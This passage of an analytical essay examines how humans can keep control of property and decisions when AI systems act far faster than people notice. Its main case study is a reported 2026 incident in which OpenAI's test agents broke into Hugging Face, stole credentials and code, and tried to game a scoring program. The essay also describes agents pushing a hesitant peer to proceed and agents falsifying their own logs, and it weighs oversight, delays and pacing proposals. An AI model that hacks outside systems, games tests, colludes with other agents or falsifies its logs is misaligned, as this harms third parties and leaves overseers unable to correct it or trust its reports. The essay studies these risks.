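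OpenAI learned partly by accident what its own agents had done. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but did not identify the system's owner. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an unrelated alert led OpenAI's staff to re-examine the tests. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

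Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, or about ten a minute, day and night. No human supervisor could have kept up with that. The investigators could not keep up either, so they had AI systems do much of the reading, though they describe those systems as often unreliable.

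The number of agents seems to have mattered at least as much as each agent's speed. A search for weaknesses is easy to divide up, and each agent could use what the others found. The agents also settled disagreements far faster than OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without permission. Another agent then posted an instruction to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

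It is not clear how much people did to stop the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' test runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, and that the attack wound down afterwards. Hugging Face's response and the end of the runs probably both helped. If the runs had been set to last a month, Hugging Face might have had to fight the attack for much longer.

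The agents were trying to pass a test, not to get money. Fortune reported in July that they were looking for the answers. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. They had misunderstood the scoring, and according to OpenAI the attack did not raise their scores. Agents like these would be hard to deter with fines or lost trade. The break-in supports the earlier worry that an AI might edit a share register like any other file while pursuing some other goal.

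Hugging Face could replace its credentials, and it found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models it hosts. OpenAI began rebuilding its own affected systems, where agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But no one could make the copied code and data private again.

### Twelve weeks before the Australian government knew

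On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident at a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The government had waited 84 days for the news, far longer than Hugging Face did.

Six to eleven weeks of that passed before OpenAI knew, depending on when in August it found out. At least ten more days passed before it told the government. For a mind running at 400 times human speed, like the fast AI service in the earlier comparison, 84 days would be 92 years. The portal's operators could not have responded to something they had not noticed or been told about, however quick their procedures were.

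### Noticing and deciding

The table sets out the five cases in which the loss is clearest.

| Case | How long it ran | When people noticed | When it stopped | What was lost | Whether anyone reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | About 20 minutes | Within minutes | By 3 p.m. the same day, after an automatic pause | Money on shares sold at freak prices | Partly: exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades |
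| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 45 minutes | At the opening, after 97 unread e-mails | When staff cut off the orders | Over $460 million | Hardly: exchanges cancelled trades in six stocks |
| The DAO, 17 June 2016 | Hours | The same day | The same day | About 3.6 million ether | Yes, after 33 days, on the main ledger |
| Beanstalk, 17 April 2022 | Seconds | Once it was over | When the theft was complete | About $182 million | No |
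| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Three days | Hugging Face within days, OpenAI on 20 July | By 13 July | Credentials, private code and some internal data | Only the credentials, which the company could replace |

In several of these cases, people took longer to find out what was happening than to decide what to do about it. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff went back to the tests and began stopping them the same day. But OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents, and an AI running at 400x could do almost ten years of thinking in that time. Even an instant shutdown on 19 July would have come six days too late for Hugging Face. If the staff on call had understood the alert of 27 June, they could have prevented the attack, which was still two weeks away.

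To respond to a warning, a person also has to understand it and have the authority to act on it. Knight had its e-mails, OpenAI had its alerts and Beanstalk's depositors had a published proposal. In each case a machine produced the warning in time, but no one had both the understanding and the authority. OpenAI acknowledges that the team that saw the message board in May knew something that the leaders who handled the July outage did not.

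*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks to infrastructure such as power grids and banks, proposes judging defences partly by the time between detecting a problem and containing it. This measure is sensible, but it leaves out the days before anyone understood the problem, so it would make OpenAI's response look faster than it was. In the teacher's case, the time should be counted from when her shares move.

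The DAO is an exception. People saw the theft on the day it happened but needed another 33 days to agree on a remedy, because thousands of independent operators had to choose which ledger to run. Exchange officials settled the flash crash in an evening because there were few of them and their rules already allowed them to cancel trades. A single keeper can correct a register quickly, but a thief then needs to deceive or bribe only that keeper.

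### Who could restore the records

Owners got their property back only where the people who controlled the records were able and willing to change them. The exchanges could have cancelled every Knight trade as easily as they cancelled the penny trades of 2010, but they chose not to because that would have taken profits from traders who had done nothing wrong. Ethereum's users could presumably have reversed the Beanstalk theft the same way they reversed the DAO theft. But by then many other people's transactions depended on the ledger staying as it was, so a reversal would have done more harm.

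This is mildly encouraging for the teacher, because her registrar could go back to an older copy of the share register. Ethereum's users took a month to undo a theft, and the owners still recovered their ether, but the thief could not spend it while people argued. If honest buyers had already bought the teacher's shares, the registrar would face the same choice as the exchanges did over Knight's trades, and might well let the buyers keep the shares.

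Stealing information is worse than tampering with an ownership record, because a registrar can restore the record from a copy, but nobody can restore a secret. The teacher's bank could have replaced her passwords if the agents at Hugging Face had taken them. But if they had taken a trade secret that gave her small company its value, a court could have awarded her damages without restoring her advantage.

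### Why the losses stayed limited

None of these events permanently deprived people at large of their property. The largest loss in the table fell on a single firm and was tiny compared with the wealth of the markets where it occurred. Human institutions were also much stronger than whatever caused the trouble. Exchanges could close, OpenAI could switch its models off, and the police and courts still worked for people. The success of these institutions is weak evidence about what would happen in a society where fast minds ran them too.

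Most of the software involved was fast but simple. Knight's system repeated one mistake four million times, and the program behind the flash crash followed a single rule. Only the Hugging Face agents did anything like planning, and they planned for days, with some failed attempts. A lawsuit would be different against an opponent that could do centuries of planning during a year's delay, and there has been no such case to study.

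The cases are also a poor guide to how often machines act before people can respond, since they include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Hugging Face might still be looking for its attacker if the two companies had not compared credentials. There are certainly other incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 cases of agents built by leading AI companies defying their users, escaping from tests or fabricating results. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing. Attempts that defenders quietly blocked are probably missing too, so it is hard to say whether the published cases overstate or understate how often machines act too fast for people to respond.

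## Protecting slow owners: fast representatives and enforced delays

The schoolteacher could guard against missed warnings by letting an AI as fast as the thief's act for her. Alternatively, lawmakers and exchanges could make every fast party wait before property changes hands, so that slow people have time to respond.

### Hiring a mind as fast as the thief's

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives the main reason to think that hiring fast representatives could work. He assumes that people could match any strategy an AI with its own goals might use to gain influence over the long-run future, and that with similar resources they would gain about as much. If so, people who own 99 per cent of the world's wealth when fast minds arrive can keep about 99 per cent. Their AI systems would protect them from theft, and also from dilution, by finding the best new investments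 as early as anyone else's.

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be second and use the same strategy. Both would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

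Christiano means that the teacher's AI would use the same planning methods as its rivals and arrive at an equally good plan by itself. Watching them and copying them would leave it permanently behind. But it needs similar resources, and speed is expensive, so the teacher would probably have to share a fast representative with thousands of other pensioners.

Christiano also discusses how the assumption could fail. He stresses most that people might never learn to build AI that reliably serves its owners. People are also fragile, so an opponent can threaten the teacher physically, while she can do little to harm a program with backup copies. A reckless AI might gain ground by taking risks that people would refuse. Some people also care less about the distant future than an AI might, so they would spend resources that the AI would invest. In the discussion that followed, he added that people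 might simply hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. He still thought the assumption was mostly true. One reader who admired the essay thought it made a better case for the opposite conclusion.

Wei Dai, who debated the idea with Christiano, doubted that an AI could both defer to its owner and keep up with rivals that defer to nobody. If the teacher misjudges which resources will matter in ten years, an AI that defers to her judgement will repeat her mistake. Christiano replied that her instructions could be broad. She could ask for wealth and influence to use later however she wants, and if she knows that others are collecting more useful resources, her AI should collect them too.

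Dai answered with an example from chess. Someone playing against a superhuman program may see that it has the better position but not know how to respond. His only remedy is to let another program choose every move for him. Similarly, the teacher's representative might match the thief only if she let it make the decisions.

Dai also suggested that a rival might deliberately choose methods that decent people would refuse to copy, such as making digital minds suffer. Christiano was not sure this was possible. Theft is a more ordinary example of such a method, since an honest representative cannot respond by stealing something back. It can only defend what the teacher has, so she also needs defence to be about as easy as attack.

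### What happens between reviews

Even a representative that matches every rival creates a new risk for the teacher, because she has to trust it with her property while instructing it and reading its reports at human speed. Shareholders already struggle to control managers who think no faster than they do. Suppose that in each year of machine time the representative has a constant 0.1 per cent chance of starting to act against her interests.

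| How often she reviews it | Machine time between reviews at 14x | At 400x | At 1,000x | Chance at 1,000x that it goes wrong before the next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 2 weeks | 13 months | 2.7 years | 0.3% |
| Every month | 14 months | 33 years | 83 years | 8% |
| Every year | 14 years | 400 years | 1,000 years | 63% |

Frequent reviews shorten the time the representative can go on misbehaving, but only if the owner can tell from its reports that something is wrong. They do not lower the chance that it goes wrong at some point in the year, which is 63 per cent at 1,000x.

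She could limit the damage by forbidding the representative to move more than 2 per cent of her pension in any calendar month. A dishonest representative could then take at most 2 per cent between monthly reviews. But an honest one couldn't move the other 98 per cent when the market changed, and rivals without such a limit would do better. Dai's objection applies here too, because the limits that make the representative safe also make it worse at matching other people's strategies.

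A second AI could check the representative at full speed, but then somebody has to check the second AI. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, concede that "there is no last checker, only the next one". They suggest modest precautions. Every AI agent should have a named human owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless somebody renews it. A separate system should record what the agent does, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their own logs.

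Lawyers will recognise most of this from powers of attorney, which let one person act for another in writing, within limits, and only until the owner withdraws the power. Companies do not seem to treat AI agents this carefully. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents, but only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, so the figures are rough.

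In Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people also lose every realistic way of reversing it. By this standard, the teacher is still in charge if she can dismiss her representative, find another one, and rely on a court to enforce the change. An expiry date on the representative's authority helps because she then keeps control without having to notice that the representative should be stopped.

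### Why people may delegate more than they want to

Competition could push owners to give up even these safeguards. Suppose one pension fund asks its members before making its largest investment each month and waits a day for their answer, while a rival fund never asks. If capital doubles every month, the cautious fund loses twelve days of growth over a year and ends up 24 per cent smaller than its rival. The same delay would leave it less than 0.2 per cent smaller if capital doubled every 15 years, as the world economy does now.

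Members of the cautious fund will notice the difference and some will leave. The others may vote to stop being asked. Everybody might prefer that all funds consult their members, yet each member has a reason to join one that does not. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise argue that people in organisations generally give control away "one delegation at a time", and that AI does not need to take it.

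Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees this happening to companies and whole countries. Each believes that powerful AI will give it power over its rivals, so none wants to hold back. Aguirre expects AI to end up with the power instead, because people will hand it over or AI will take it. He argues for this but doesn't measure how quickly people delegate. The two-fund example suggests that the pressure would depend heavily on growth. In an economy that still doubled every 15 years, the teacher would lose almost nothing by insisting on being asked.

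If the law made every fund wait a day, the cautious fund would no longer be at a disadvantage, which is an argument for imposing delays on everybody at once.

### Pausing the whole market

Stock exchanges already impose delays when prices fall sharply. American exchanges stop all trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. They close for the day if it falls 20 per cent. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the exchanges set these levels in calm times, so nobody has to decide in a panic whether to halt trading.

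The evidence that such halts calm a market is mixed. They stopped American trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On three of those days, the index closed even lower than the 7 per cent fall that had triggered the halt. It might have fallen further without the halt, but there is no way to test this. China fared worse in January 2016 with a scheme that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent move and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent move. The market reached both limits on the scheme's first day and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could trap them. The authorities abandoned the scheme that week.

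A halt would help the teacher in a repeat of the flash crash, when a stop-loss order might sell her shares at an absurd price. It would not help against a thief who alters the share register, because the theft would not move the price. A mind running at 1,000x could also use the 15-minute halt, the equivalent of more than ten days, to plan what it will do when the market reopens.

### Removing the prize for being first

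Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed a change to the way exchanges work on ordinary days. They studied brief gaps between the price of S&P 500 futures and the price of a fund that tracks the same index. Traders can profit from such a gap by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. A typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed, even though traders had spent a great deal on speed.

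They recommended frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them together at a single price. Exchanges now handle each order as it arrives.

Suppose the teacher's fund is offering 1,000 shares at $40 when news breaks that makes them worth $41. Trader A can react in one millisecond and trader B in two, while the fund needs 50 milliseconds to withdraw its offer. On an ordinary exchange, A buys all the shares at $40 and makes $1,000 at the fund's expense. B gets nothing, which gives it a strong motive to buy faster equipment.

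With a batch auction every tenth of a second, if news breaks 30 milliseconds into the interval, the fund has 70 milliseconds to withdraw its offer. Even if it fails, A no longer wins by ordering first. If A bids $40 and B bids $40.50, B gets the shares. Each has a reason to outbid the other until almost no profit is left, so the fund sells its shares for close to $41.

A's speed still matters if the news breaks just before the auction. But there is only one millisecond in each interval when A can still react and B cannot, which is 1 per cent of the time. In general, the share of the time in which a faster party has this advantage is

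(slower reaction time − faster reaction time) / length of the interval

The teacher herself might take ten minutes to read the news and decide what to do. Auctions every tenth of a second would always be over before she reacted, while a daily auction would put her at a disadvantage only 0.7 per cent of the time. But the example suggests that she may not need daily auctions, because A and B bid against each other for her shares even if she is asleep. She does need several fast traders who have not agreed to keep the price down.

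Batch auctions don't remove the advantage of better judgement. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed has the equivalent of 100 seconds to think between auctions held every tenth of a second, and almost three years between daily auctions. If it works out something about a company that no other bidder has, it can still buy a slower owner's shares for less than they are worth.

### Time to object

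Preventing theft requires a different kind of delay, between when someone requests a transfer and when it takes effect. The delay has to be long enough for the owner to notice the request, understand it and object, and Beanstalk's one-day wait was too short.

If the teacher checks her account once a week, a one-day delay gives her only a one-in-seven chance of seeing a false transfer before it goes through. A ten-day delay would always leave her at least three days to object. If she checks once a month, a ten-day delay would let her catch only a third of false transfers, and a thief who knew her habits would make the transfer just after she had looked.

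A fast representative could check the register every second and phone her at once if anyone tried to move her shares. Unlike the representative in Christiano's argument, it needs no power to trade, only the power to object. If it goes wrong, it may block a sale she wanted or fail to warn her, but it cannot take her shares. She loses them only if a thief acts while it is failing, though a clever thief would try to arrange that. The same representative could read proposals to change the rules of a digital token project, where the code can enforce a delay between every successful vote and any movement of money.

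Delays would also settle some disputes about honest buyers. If every buyer knows that a transfer becomes final only after ten days without an objection, nobody can fairly claim to have relied on the transfer before then. The stolen shares could not be transferred millions of times in the meantime, because each transfer would start its own ten-day wait.

A fast opponent might still hide one dangerous notice among thousands of harmless ones. If it ran at 1,000x and filed one notice per day of machine time, the teacher would receive 1,000 every calendar day. The rules would need to limit how many notices each party could file per calendar month, or she would have to trust her AI to pick out the ones that matter.

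Long delays are also costly in a fast economy. If capital doubles every month, money left idle for a week misses out on growth of about 17 per cent. Investors would look for ways round the delay, which slows fast parties only if they have no other route. They might trade private promises to deliver shares later, and these could change hands a thousand times while the register showed a single pending transfer.

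It seems better to let owners choose their own delays. The teacher hardly ever sells, so she could put a ten-day lock on her shares and lose almost nothing, while active traders went on trading without delay. The lock would not protect her against a legislature that could abolish it overnight, so the legislature's notice periods would also have to run in calendar time and be long enough for people like her to organise.

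### Slowing AI development itself

All these delays are meant for a world where fast minds already exist, and they work only if courts and registrars can still make those minds wait. Governments could also slow the minds themselves, or postpone more capable ones. Aguirre proposes hard limits on the computation companies may use to train and run AI systems, partly to keep the systems from operating too quickly. He would write the limits into law and build them into the chips, and he considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware.

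Proposals from inside the industry have been milder. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the option to slow down later and were not calling for an immediate slowdown.

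Governments could already delay or suspend individual products. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. Research inside a company is much harder for outsiders to see than a product launch.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He thinks that even an extra year or two, spent on making AI reliably do what people intend, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with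 access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China.

*Who Can Say No?* followed in October. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each AI company to say who inside and outside the company can stop a project, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. For each new generation of AI, the company would publish how long the system took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. It would also state beforehand which checks must be complete before the next step. They do not ask anyone to slow down. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the proposal.

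The two published times would show whether checking was falling behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that OpenAI took about two months to understand the first signs of trouble with its agents. A supervisor who takes that long to understand a warning cannot control a process that takes its next irreversible step after two weeks.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, the overall pace of progress, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a new model to help build the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, while Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law. If people again needed about two months to understand the warning signs in a new model, the 14-day wait would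 end more than six weeks too soon, but the legal one would be about long enough.

This would give the teacher more calendar time before more capable AI systems arrive, but it would not make an existing system think more slowly or protect her shares from a thief who already had one. Registrars could use the extra time to introduce locks and keep better backups, and she could use it to buy assets while she still has savings to spare.

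### One company's delay is another's lead

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes an industry in which many leaders think a slowdown may be necessary but no single company can risk slowing down alone. AI companies seem to face the same kind of choice as the two sides in Salib and Goldstein's game, because a company that waits can't count on its rivals to wait too.

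Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's claim, in his second essay, that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose it by observing one 90-day wait that its nearest rival ignored. The world would then get the same AI a little later, from a less cautious company.

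One answer is to bind everyone by law, as Amodei now wants. An American law would not apply in China, so he would also restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and make it harder to steal models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. These measures are meant to preserve an American lead long enough to use part of it for safety work, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate.

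Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract whose binding stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, as many treaties do, so that no company has to go first. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* had already criticised a weaker version of this idea, an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them never would. Requiring only some of the companies to sign avoids that problem, but it leaves the rest free to race. Until enough companies sign, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each one to publish its checking times and stopping rules, which reveals little to competitors and barely slows them down.

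Any agreement also depends on outsiders being able to check whether companies keep it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, so no outsider can confirm that the company postponed it. Anthropic also decides itself which research counts as safety work, and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

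Other critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic is winning the race, was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his first essay, and should not be trusted to set the pace. An AI start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker also fears that officials could switch off the whole industry while the largest companies write the rules for them. Both objections apply on a smaller scale to the teacher's registrar, because anyone who can delay transfers can also delay an honest one or let a friend's through.

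### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay and that it could last longer. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time, and that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens already moved. Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence.

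Governments were less enthusiastic about slowing down. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's development. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could let governments hear about incidents sooner but does not require anyone to wait.

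Some American legislators want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The 60-to-90-day wait was still only a suggestion to Congress, and Anthropic could change its own 14-day wait whenever it liked.
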